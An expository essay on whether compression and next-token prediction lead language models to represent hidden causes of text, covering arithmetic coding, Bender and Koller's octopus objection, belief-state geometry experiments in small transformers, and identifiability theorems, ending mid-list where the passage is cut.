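# Whether compression and next-token prediction lead language models to learn the hidden causes of text

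## Text prediction as compression, and the argument that it reveals hidden causes

A language model is a program that reads a text up to some point and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. In information theory, this is the same task as compressing the text, which means writing it in as few bits as possible while keeping every word recoverable. Many researchers also argue that a model cannot compress text very well without representing what produced it, including the grammar of the language, the situation the text describes, and the writer's beliefs and aims. Something that shaped the data but does not appear in it is called a *latent variable*. Researchers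 disagree about whether prediction alone leads a model to represent latent variables, and about how anyone could tell if it did.

### From predictor to compressor

*Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to encode a text as a short string of bits. The sender and receiver hold identical copies of the model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. The sender keeps the share of the actual first token, divides it among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text, so the sender transmits just enough binary digits to specify one. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and at each step picks the token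 whose share contains the number.

Take a language with only two words, *a* and *b*, and the text *aab*. Let the model give *a* a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.82 after one *a* and 0.89 after two. The interval shrinks to 0–0.5, then to 0–0.41, and the final *b* takes the top 11 per cent of that, from about 0.365 to 0.41. The digits 01100 are enough, because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 0.375 and 0.406. The width of the final interval, 0.045, is the probability that the model gave to the text as a whole, and a narrower interval needs more digits. The exact relation is logarithmic, and it defines the *code length* of a text under a model:

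code length = the sum, over all tokens, of −log₂(probability the model gave to that token)

For *aab* this comes to 4.5 bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, a token with probability 1/8 takes three, and a token the model was nearly sure of takes almost none. The code the sender transmits is slightly longer, but *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for the whole text, whatever its length. The average code length per token is the *cross-entropy loss*, which next-token training minimises. So anyone who trains a language model in the usual way is also training a compressor, even if they never use it to compress a file.

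Mazor and colleagues prove that a good compressor yields a good predictor if it preserves alphabetical order, meaning that texts which sort earlier receive codes which sort earlier. Arithmetic coding has this property. The result does not hold for all compressors if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), as cryptographers widely believe they do. For example, suppose each document consists of a long string of digits followed by the short secret key from which a cryptographic generator computed them. A compressor that reads the whole document first can transmit only the key. A next-token predictor has to predict the digits before it sees the key, and with any feasible amount of computing time it cannot distinguish them from coin flips, so no practical amount of next-token training will uncover the text's short and simple hidden cause.

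### The argument and its origins

The idea that prediction draws on knowledge of the language is older than language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. The guesser got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon put a dash for each correct guess and wrote out the right letter for each miss. He observed that an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses, could restore the passage from this shortened text, which therefore carries all the information of the original. Shannon credited the guesser's success to an implicit knowledge of words, idioms, clichés and grammar. He estimated that encoding a letter of English takes 4.7 bits knowing only the alphabet, 4.14 knowing how common each letter is, and 3.56 knowing the common pairs. With up to 100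 letters of context, it takes roughly one bit. Much of that last drop must come from structure well above spelling, though the experiment does not separate grammar from subject matter.

Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into a general theory of learning in 1964. His *Abstracts of Selected Publications* outlines a scheme in which every computer program that could have produced the data is a candidate explanation, shorter programs start with more weight, and predictions average over all the candidates. Delétang and colleagues give the resulting guarantee that the code length under this mixture exceeds the code length under any single candidate by at most the length of that candidate's program. So if a program can describe the process that generated the data, not knowing that process in advance adds at most a fixed amount to the code length. Solomonoff immediately applied the scheme to language,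 looking for the "optimum" phrase structure grammar for a set of strings, which was already a search for a hidden cause through compression. The theory carries over to neural networks only in a limited way, because no computer can run the full mixture and the guarantee concerns only the predictions. It leaves open whether anything inside a predictor corresponds to the true process.

The best-known recent statement of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that a model can only predict a token well if it understands "the underlying reality" that produced it. Sutskever granted that prediction is statistics, but asked what in the world creates those statistics. For people, his answer was their thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which "could be deduced from next-token prediction". In another remark that year,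 quoted in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), he said that good compression must extract "all the hidden secrets" in the data. The same paper notes the oddity that mathematicians and computer scientists often equate understanding with compression, while philosophers who study understanding give compression a much smaller place. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calls Sutskever's intuition natural but not formal. That seems right, because the intuition does not specify what would count as having extracted a secret. Sutskever also does not hold that present models have fully reached this understanding. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

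### Bender and Koller's objection

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model which sees only text cannot, even in principle, learn what the text means. The argument depends on their definitions. *Form* is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. *Communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to achieve by an utterance, and it concerns something outside language, such as a window that should be open, a bank balance or an imagined world. Meaning is the relation between expressions and the intents they can evoke, and to understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. *Conventional meaning* is an intermediate step between expression and intent, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across its uses. A text corpus contains expressions but neither intents nor conventional meanings, so they argue that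 it offers no signal from which to learn how expressions connect to either.

Bender and Koller's main illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, studies the patterns for a long time, and then impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. It can only repeat a phrase that followed similar messages before ("Cool idea, great job!"). When the islander asks how to fight off a bear with a couple of sticks, it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller also give two simpler examples. In one, a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, but has never seen a program's inputs and outputs, must say what a program prints. In the other, a model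 that has read English text, and has separately seen unlabelled photographs, must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller concede that these tests are unfair because the training data lack exactly what the tests require, and say that this is their point.

Bender and Koller anticipate several replies. One is that GitHub contains unit tests, which pair programs with expected results. They answer that a learner able to recognise and interpret such tests has partial access to meaning as well as form. Another is that enough text might suffice. They answer that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. This second answer is weaker than the rest of their case because it treats memorisation as the only alternative to meaning. According to the compression argument, a predictor that has found the regularities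 behind the islanders' messages can also respond to messages it has never seen. Bender and Koller do allow that models learn "some reflection of meaning". Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, describe how this might happen. Speakers mostly avoid contradicting themselves, so a text that mentions the writer's two cats seldom goes on to deny that the writer has a cat, and a model that learns which sentences occur together also learns something about which ones conflict.

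Bender and Koller also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got a useless answer. Current models handle such questions easily, so the octopus story is a poor guide to what a language model will fail at. Their success does not refute the argument as stated, because developers now train models on images, human feedback and the results of running code as well as on text, and Bender and Koller accept that such data can carry meaning.

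### Two authors and two words

An example simple enough to work out by hand shows where the two sides differ. Each document has one author, either Ann or Ben with equal probability, and is unsigned. Every word is *a* or *b*. Ann writes *a* 90 per cent of the time and Ben writes it 10 per cent of the time, and each chooses every word independently of the others.

Across the whole collection the two words are equally common, so a predictor that ignores authorship gives each a probability of 1/2 and needs one bit per word, or 100 bits for a 100-word document. A predictor that knew the author would need an average of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits per word, or 46.9 bits. A predictor that has to infer the author as it reads can average Ann's probability for the whole text with Ben's. This average is at least half the true author's probability, and halving a probability adds one bit,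 so inferring the author adds at most one bit, for a total of about 48. This is Solomonoff's guarantee with two candidates instead of infinitely many.

The inference itself takes one line. Each *a* multiplies the odds in favour of Ann by nine and each *b* divides them by nine. If *d* stands for the number of *a*'s so far minus the number of *b*'s, then:

odds that Ann is the author = 9^*d*

probability that the next word is *a* = 0.1 + 0.8 × (probability that Ann is the author)

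When *d* is 0, 1 or 2, the probability that the next word is *a* is 0.5, 0.82 or 0.89 respectively, the same values used to encode *aab* above. For larger *d*, the probability stays close to 0.9.

These formulas depend on the text only through *d*, the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s. A summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does is called a *sufficient statistic*. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) use this notion to work out what an ideal next-token predictor has to encode. They show that for a source that picks one of several hypotheses and then draws words from it, the probability of each hypothesis, given the text so far, is a sufficient statistic. The running count *d* is also one, since it can be converted into the belief about the author, and back, without loss. A network that tracked only *d* would therefore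 predict exactly as well as one that tracked the probability of Ann, even if nothing inside it would naturally be described as an opinion about who is writing.

The names are arbitrary too. A network could count *b*'s minus *a*'s, or three times the difference, and its predictions would not change. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the general result that any invertible linear change to a sufficient summary produces another sufficient summary. In the example, a network can learn to sort the documents perfectly into two piles and still be unable to tell which pile belongs to the woman called Ann. The text establishes a distinction without establishing what in the world the distinction is about, which is a small example of much of what troubles Bender and Koller.

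If Ann and Ben both use *a* 90 per cent of the time, the odds on who wrote a text stay even, knowing the author saves no bits, and no amount of data or training will separate them. If we instead keep their original habits but attribute them to a single author, who wakes up each morning in an *a* mood or a *b* mood and writes one document, every text has the same probability as it did with two authors. A latent variable is *identifiable* if the data determine it uniquely, rather than only up to alternatives that predict equally well. In this second case, the data can identify a two-way split between documents, but not whether the split is between two people or one person's two moods.

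There is also the matter of cruder methods. The average code lengths for 100 words are as follows.

| What the predictor uses | Bits per 100 words |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the document | 100 |
| The previous word only | 68.3 |
| The previous five words | 49.6 |
| All the words so far | 47.9 |
| The author's identity, known from the start | 46.9 |

A predictor that uses only the previous five words achieves about 97 per cent of the saving that full inference does. Its score alone, a little under half a bit per word, gives no reason to suspect that it keeps no lasting record of the author.

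### What has to hold for the argument to go through

The example suggests four conditions under which good prediction would bring a model to represent a hidden cause.

1. The cause leaves a trace in the text. Ann and Ben must write differently, and a model with limited computing time must be able to detect the difference, which the documents with a cryptographic key do not allow.
2. Representing the cause is the cheapest way to use that trace. If the last five words do nearly as well at less expense, a model has little to gain from anything more.
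3. Training finds that solution. The step from five words to the whole document is worth 1.7 bits in 100, and a training procedure that improves weights by small adjustments may stop short of it or settle on some other approximation.
4. What the model has found is the cause, and not an equivalent summary. A count of words, a belief about an author and a belief about a mood all give the same predictions.

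Sutskever goes straight from good prediction to the underlying reality without addressing the last three conditions. Bender and Koller's objection mainly concerns the last one. It is strongest where the cause is a particular thing in the world, such as a coconut, and weaker where the cause is a pattern that can be identified from the text itself. How far each condition holds is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between kinds of hidden cause.

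### The description of the model

Condition 2 speaks of the cheapest solution, and ordinary training measures only part of the cost. Code length as defined above assumes that the receiver already has the model. The *minimum description length* principle, or MDL, charges for the model as well. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write it as choosing the model that minimises

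|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits it takes to write down the model and |D:H| is the code length of the data under that model. Cross-entropy loss corresponds to |D:H| alone.

Suppose that a program which infers the author takes 1,000 bits more to write down than one which treats every word as a coin flip, but saves about 52 bits on each document. MDL would then favour representing the author only in a collection of at least 20 documents. Ordinary training does not count the bits needed to describe the weights, so a network may learn a real regularity from less evidence than MDL would require. It may also store the training documents themselves. Its loss on those documents then falls towards zero, but its weights have to hold the 48 bits or so per document that are no longer counted in the loss, and it predicts new documents no better than before. *Memorisation* is storing information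 about particular training sequences that does not help to predict new ones. Developers often penalise large weights to discourage it, but Abudy and colleagues point out that a numerically small weight can have many digits, and that in principle a single weight could encode an entire corpus.

A measure of compression can also include the size of the model. The direct way is to add the size of the weights to that of the compressed data, which greatly increases the total for large networks. Delétang and colleagues had a model that compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size, but the total was fourteen times the original size once they counted the weights. The other way is prequential coding, in which the sender encodes each stretch of text before training the model on it. The receiver trains an identical copy on the same text as it arrives, so the sender transmits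 the training program but never the weights. The total code length is then the sum of the losses during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts a 2023 talk, "Compression for AGI", in which Jack Rae proposed the area under the training loss curve as a practical measure of compression for this reason. A model scores well on this measure by learning quickly from text it has not seen, which memorisation does not help with. The measure still gives only one number for the whole text, and two models can get the same number by exploiting different regularities.

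### Looking inside: probes, interventions and transfer tests

To find out what a model represents, researchers therefore have to look beyond its score. As a network processes a text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some variable from these activations. For Ann and Ben, a researcher would record the activations after each word, compute the correct probability of Ann from the formula, and train the probe to predict that probability from the activations.

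Zhang and colleagues did this for several artificial sources. In one, each sequence consisted of numbers drawn from a bell curve whose centre and spread varied from sequence to sequence. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to predict the next number, and their probes recovered the quantities that an ideal statistician would keep. They used a very simple probe, a single layer, because a powerful one might compute those quantities itself from other information in the activations. They also tried sequences centred far from those in training. To check whether the network was simply storing its input, they tried to recover the first ten numbers from the activations at the tenth. They recovered the tenth perfectly but the previous nine only noisily, although the activations had ample room for all ten. Shai and colleagues added further controls in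 their own study. They fitted the probe on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, and they repeated the fit with shuffled targets, where it failed as expected.

With these precautions, a probe can show that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. It also cannot be used to distinguish a belief from a count. The kind of probe that Zhang and colleagues used passes a weighted sum through a function that turns it into probabilities. The same calculation converts *d* into the probability of Ann, so the probe would find a perfect match even in a network that only counts words.

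An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the variable. The researcher changes the activations in the middle of a computation and observes the output. If some direction in the activations carries the tally, changing its value from +10 to −10 should lower the predicted probability of *a* from 0.9 to 0.1, as if the document were Ben's. If the probability changes this way, the prediction depends on the variable. Otherwise, the probe may have picked up a by-product, or the network may hold a second copy that the researcher didn't change. A large change can also put the network into a state that no real text would produce, where its behaviour may not be a good guide to how it normally works.

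Transfer tests put the network in an unusual situation instead of examining its internals. For example, a researcher can give it a document of twenty *a*'s followed by five *b*'s. If the network infers the author from the whole document, it will still expect *a* with probability 0.9, but if it uses only the last five words, it will expect *a* with probability 0.1. Such documents are so rare in the training data that the difference has almost no effect on the loss. In a more elaborate test, the *inductive-bias probe*, the researcher fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on a small new task and checks whether it generalises according to the proposed hidden state. The researcher might label a few documents "Ann" or "Ben" and see whether the model labels others by author or by their most recent words. Labelling by author is evidence that the model represents the distinction in a form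 it can use for other tasks, and the labels also supply the names that the text could not. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the author but learn an easier feature during the brief fine-tuning. Success also doesn't show that there are two authors, since the model would learn the labels just as readily if they came from a world with a single writer whose mood changed.

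## Hidden Markov processes: transformers that track the state of a known source

In the example of Ann and Ben, the author stays the same for the whole document, but many hidden causes change as a text goes on, as when a sentence moves from its subject to its verb or a story moves to a new scene. The simplest source of this kind is a *hidden Markov model*. It has a set of hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and either stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the tokens. A researcher who builds such a source can calculate what an ideal observer should believe about its state after any text, and compare that with a network's activations.

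### Updating a belief

A *belief state* is the probability distribution over a source's hidden states, given the tokens seen so far. Write it as a row of numbers, η, with one probability for each state. For each token x there is a table T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. When the observer reads x, the belief changes as follows:

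new belief = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

The numerator gives, for each state, the probability that the source emitted x and ended up in that state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, sums these probabilities to give the total probability of x. Dividing by that total makes the new belief sum to 1.

Shai and colleagues illustrate the rule with a source named Zero-One-Random, which repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Its three states, *zero*, *one* and *random*, are named after what it emits next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. The probability that the source was in *one* and emitted a 1 is 1/3, and the probability that it was in *random* and emitted a 1 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. Since *one* leads to *random* and *random* leads to *zero*, the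 observer now gives *random* a probability of 2/3 and *zero* a probability of 1/3. If the next token is also a 1, the source must have been in *random*, because *zero* always emits a 0. The source is now in *zero*, and the observer will know its state from then on.

| Text so far | Belief (zero, one, random) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the next two are 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
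| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The next token is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1 at the start, after 10, and after 01. But the beliefs in these three cases give different predictions about the tokens that follow it. After 10, for instance, the next two tokens cannot both be 0, while after 01 they are both 0 half the time.

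### Why predicting one token at a time involves the whole future

A network trained only to predict the next token still has a reason to keep these three beliefs apart, because training counts the loss at every position. If a 0 follows 10, the source must be in state *one*, and the next token is certain to be a 1. If the first token is a 0, the next is a 1 with probability only 2/3. A predictor that merged the belief after 10 with the belief before any token would get at least one of these predictions wrong. Networks trained on Othello moves do, however, sometimes merge boards that allow the same legal moves.

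The same reasoning holds for any source. The probability of a future string is the product of the next-token probabilities along it. So if two pasts give different probabilities for future strings, their next-token probabilities must differ after some continuation. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed-size set of numbers. To predict as well as possible at every position, it must keep a sufficient statistic for the whole future in those numbers, which is more than it needs for the next token alone. Shai and colleagues take this result from *computational mechanics*, which researchers first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

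It also follows that predicting a source well is different from copying its generator. A program that generates Zero-One-Random needs three states, and its current state is always definite. A predictor needs seven beliefs, three that are certain of the state and four uncertain ones that it passes through first. For other sources, the difference between the number of states and the number of beliefs is much larger. The predictor has to learn both the rules of the source and how to infer the source's current state from the text. There is also no single true generator to copy, because infinitely many hidden Markov models give exactly the same probabilities to every text. Shai and colleagues expect a network's beliefs to match those for a minimal model.

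The argument is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A transformer has access to all the earlier tokens in its window, so it could in principle recompute everything at each position and keep no running summary. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) makes this point about the architecture, and *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves a version of it, showing that for some sources there are next-token predictors whose last layer does not hold a belief state. On Zero-One-Random, a transformer could pass only "even odds" to its output at the start, after 10 and after 01. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) therefore adds a second training task, in which the network also predicts its own next hidden state, to push it towards a compact summary. Shai and colleagues hypothesize, more modestly, that in ordinary transformers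 the information needed to predict the whole future is present somewhere among the layers at each position, though not necessarily in the last one.

### The fractal in the residual stream

Their main experiment used a source named Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C, one for each state. At each step the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9, or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that matches its state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. Because any state can emit any token, an observer who sees only the tokens can never be certain of the state. An observer who starts with no information and reads an A gives state A a probability of 0.85. A second A raises this to 0.97, whereas a B lowers it to 0.36 and raises the probability of state B to 0.59.

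A belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Reading a token squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and the next token squeezes that copy again. The beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict Mess3 in windows of ten tokens. They recorded the final residual stream for every possible input and used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that best matched the correct beliefs. The activations reproduced the fractal when projected onto the plane these sums define. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the result passed their controls with held-out data and shuffled beliefs.

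In Mess3, the belief and the next-token prediction carry the same information. With these settings, the probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A. Any network that predicts Mess3 well therefore has to produce the fractal at its output, which makes the fractal less surprising than it looks. The experiment further shows that a linear map can recover the beliefs from the activations. This was not guaranteed, because a transformer's last step uses weighted sums of its activations to compute the logarithms of the probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

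A second source separates beliefs from next-token predictions. Random-random-XOR emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. No two tokens are correlated, so a predictor gains nothing until it combines several of them and works out where in the cycle it is. The source has five states, but an observer passes through 36 distinct beliefs about the current state, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs with a linear map only when they combined the activations of all the layers; no single layer was enough, including the final one. They then measured the distance between every pair of recovered beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31 per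 cent.

Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to the beliefs, so the 0.95 mostly confirms that the fit worked. The 0.31 is more informative because it rules out the possibility that the network held only next-token predictions and the regression merely rearranged them. Some caution is still warranted, because combining the layers gives the regression several times as many numbers to draw on, and the shuffled and held-out controls that Shai and colleagues report are for Mess3.

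The experiments also do not show that prediction requires a linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights set by hand by Rick Goldstein, that predicts random-random-XOR perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. Training by small adjustments produced the linear arrangement, even though the task did not require it. Shai and colleagues also made no interventions, so their results do not show whether the network computes its predictions from the beliefs that the regression found.

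Longer training does not always bring a network closer to the ideal. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained sixteen networks on Mess3 for ten times as long. The excess loss (the gap between the network's loss and the best possible one) and the probe's error fell together, each roughly as a power of the number of training steps, but this does not establish that better beliefs caused the better predictions. In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact belief for every text, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was settling on a slightly different representation that it could compute.

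### How attention constrains the update

The belief update is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before it. A transformer processes all positions at once, and the *attention* mechanism in a layer can only add up contributions from the positions so far. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer deals with this when it learns Mess3. In their account, attention computes a sum:

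belief after attention = average belief + the sum, over all tokens so far, of (belief about the present state given that token alone − average belief)

The average belief is the one an observer holds before reading anything. A token's contribution fades with its age, because the source may have changed state since. If x is the chance of moving to each other state, a token from n steps ago keeps (1 − 3x)^n of its original weight. With the settings above, a token from ten steps ago keeps about a fifth.

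This sum counts each token as independent information. Several A's in a row carry overlapping information, so a long run of them pushes the "probability" of state A above 1. The activations after attention form a fractal with the wrong shape. The next component, a small network that works on each position separately, reshapes it into the correct one.

Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention weights from the source before comparing them with those of trained networks, and the two matched closely. The weights depended on how far back a token was and hardly at all on which token it was. The theory also predicts a limit on networks with a single attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism). If x is greater than 1/3, the source is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so an A seen one step ago counts as evidence against state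 A. One head should not be able to represent this, because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did predict such sources worse, and they learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry. When the researchers added a second head, the two heads had opposite effects and together produced the alternating pattern.

This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the theory predicts how the parts of the network work and where a smaller network fails. It also shows that the network computes an approximation to Bayes's rule that suits its architecture and then corrects it, rather than applying the rule step by step. The theory has been worked out only for one-layer networks on the Mess3 family. It fits best when each state emits its own token 20 to 60 per cent of the time, but in the original experiment the figure was 85 per cent.

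### Several hidden causes at once

A real text has many hidden causes, and the number of combinations of their states grows exponentially with the number of causes. Five causes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them together varies in 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs about each cause vary in only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, and they lose no information if the causes remain independent given the observed tokens.

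In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about several sources or a separate belief about each. They ran five small sources side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and encoded each combination of outputs as one of 432 tokens. The tokens gave no sign of having five parts. At the start of training, the network's activations were spread over roughly 100 dimensions. By the end, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of their variation, close to the 10 that separate beliefs require. The beliefs about the five sources lay in directions nearly at right angles to one another. Lack of space does not explain the result, because it also held for a network with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint belief. The division into parts was already visible in the vectors that the network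 assigns to tokens before it uses any context.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are noise, but a token that looks wrong for one source is probably noise, and so gives no information about the other sources either. This links the beliefs about the five sources, and a network that tracks each source separately predicts less well than it could. The networks' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the amount of noise. With a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy, but with 20 per cent noise they stayed close to the separate beliefs.

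Training therefore favours splitting the source into parts, at least for a time, even when this increases the code length. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find separate hidden causes inside a network, but it does not follow from compression, since a network that keeps the causes linked compresses better here. Simple recurrent networks showed the same tendency, though less cleanly at larger sizes. In all of these sources, as in Mess3, the belief about each part corresponds one to one with the prediction of that part's next output. The experiments therefore test how a network arranges its beliefs, but provide no new evidence about whether it keeps information that matters only for the more distant future.

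### Evidence for a common cause, and sequences never seen in training

A network might match the ideal beliefs on its training source by learning each case separately. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested whether small networks can also infer a cause from a combination of evidence they have never had to use. Their source emits tokens in groups of three, one each for the sign (plus or minus) of a cause and its two effects, in random order. Each effect has the same sign as the cause with probability p. There are three such systems, which Mohammadpour and Franke call contexts, each with its own six tokens and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

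When the effects come first, the network has to infer the cause. If p is 0.8, a single plus effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is plus. Two plus effects make them 16 to 1, and one of each leaves them even. In one context, the researchers withheld all training on predicting the cause after both effects. A network could learn this kind of inference only from the other two contexts, which use entirely different tokens. The researchers trained 45 networks this way, each with 4,051 parameters.

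The networks generalised imperfectly to the withheld cases, where their error was about ten times their average but still far below that of a random baseline. They nearly always identified the missing token as the cause. When both effects agreed, their predictions shifted in the right direction, but too little.

Mohammadpour and Franke traced both the success and the shortfall to the same mechanism. The networks represented tokens with the same role similarly in all three contexts, so their way of processing a plus effect in one context also worked in another. Attention then took roughly the average of the two tokens read so far. The average of two plus effects points the same way as one plus effect and is no larger, so the result distinguishes only between plus, minus and undecided. The network represents how strong the evidence is through *layer normalisation*, which rescales the activations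 to a standard size before the output. The rest of the activation vector is smaller after two effects than after one, so the rescaling enlarges the part that carries the belief. In the withheld context, this shrinkage was only 67 per cent of what it was elsewhere, so the network gave the second effect too little weight.

They also intervened to test whether the network uses a belief about the cause. If it does, changing that belief should change its prediction of an effect that has not yet appeared. With p at 0.8, for example, raising the probability of a plus cause from 0.5 to 0.9 should raise the probability of a plus effect from 0.5 to 0.74. They shifted the activations along the direction that carried the belief and measured both predictions. The two changed together nearly as Bayes's rule requires, most accurately in the context with the strongest link between cause and effect. This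 goes further than the regressions on Mess3 because it shows that one internal quantity controls several predictions, as a belief about a hidden cause should.

Two features of the set-up limit how far the result applies to ordinary text. The cause appears as a token in every group, so the networks are trained directly to predict it, whereas writers seldom state their intentions next to their words. The networks also learn which variable links the other two, but the data don't establish the direction of causation, because the tokens could have had exactly the same probabilities if one effect had produced the "cause", which then produced the other effect.

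### What the identifiability theorems add

Experiments examine particular networks. Identifiability theorems ask what has to be true of every network that predicts equally well. They rely on the last step of a language model, which turns the text so far into a vector f(text) and compares it with a vector g(token) for each possible next token:

probability of a token is proportional to exp(f(text) · g(token))

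In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove that if two models give the same next-token probabilities after every text, the parts of their f vectors that affect the output are linear transformations of each other. The other parts can be anything, but there are none if the model meets the *diversity condition*, which requires the f vectors and the differences between the g vectors each to spread over all the available dimensions. Under suitable conditions, a linear pattern in one model, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", then appears in every equivalent model.

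Large language models have tens of thousands of tokens and plausibly meet the diversity condition, but the small sources do not. With only two tokens, as in random-random-XOR, perfect prediction fixes just one of the 64 directions in the final layer. The theorem also concerns only the next token. In a model that meets the condition and predicts perfectly, any two texts with the same next-token probabilities get identical final vectors, even if the probabilities of later tokens differ. This is consistent with the failure to find the beliefs in the final layer for random-random-XOR. It also means the theorem cannot guarantee that the final layer represents a belief about the whole future. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the analysis approximately to earlier layers, as long as the later layers do not distort distances too much. The extension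 does not apply when later layers merge distinct beliefs, because merging distorts distances too much.

These theorems also require exactly equal probabilities, which real training never reaches, and they do not cover near misses without further assumptions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models can have almost the same probabilities and yet have final vectors that no linear transformation brings close to each other. In the paper's construction, both models give nearly all the probability to the same token. They differ in how they divide the tiny remainder among the wrong tokens, which hardly affects the loss but determines which vectors lie near each other. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in trained image classifiers. In tests on artificial data, however, wider networks ended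 up with more similar representations, so the worst case may be less typical of large models. Their result about near-perfect loss also assumes that each input has only one correct answer, which is rarely true of the next word in a text.

None of this yet connects the vectors to hidden causes. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to make that connection. In their model, a set of hidden concepts c, such as a topic or a sentiment, generates both the text so far and the next token. Their theorem states that the final vector is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the beliefs about the concepts:

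f(text) ≈ A · log p(c | text) + b

Here A is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector, and log p(c | text) is the vector of log-probabilities of every combination of concepts, given the text. If this result holds for ordinary language models, it is close to a formal version of Sutskever's claim. Whether it holds depends on the assumptions.

1. The concepts are discrete, and the text so far affects the next token only through them.
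2. The model has enough data and capacity, and good enough training, to predict the true next-token probabilities.
3. The diversity condition holds for the token vectors.
4. The text and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
5. Any single token, taken on its own, changes the probabilities of the concepts very little.
6. Given the text, seeing one next token instead of another hardly changes the log-probability of any combination of concepts.

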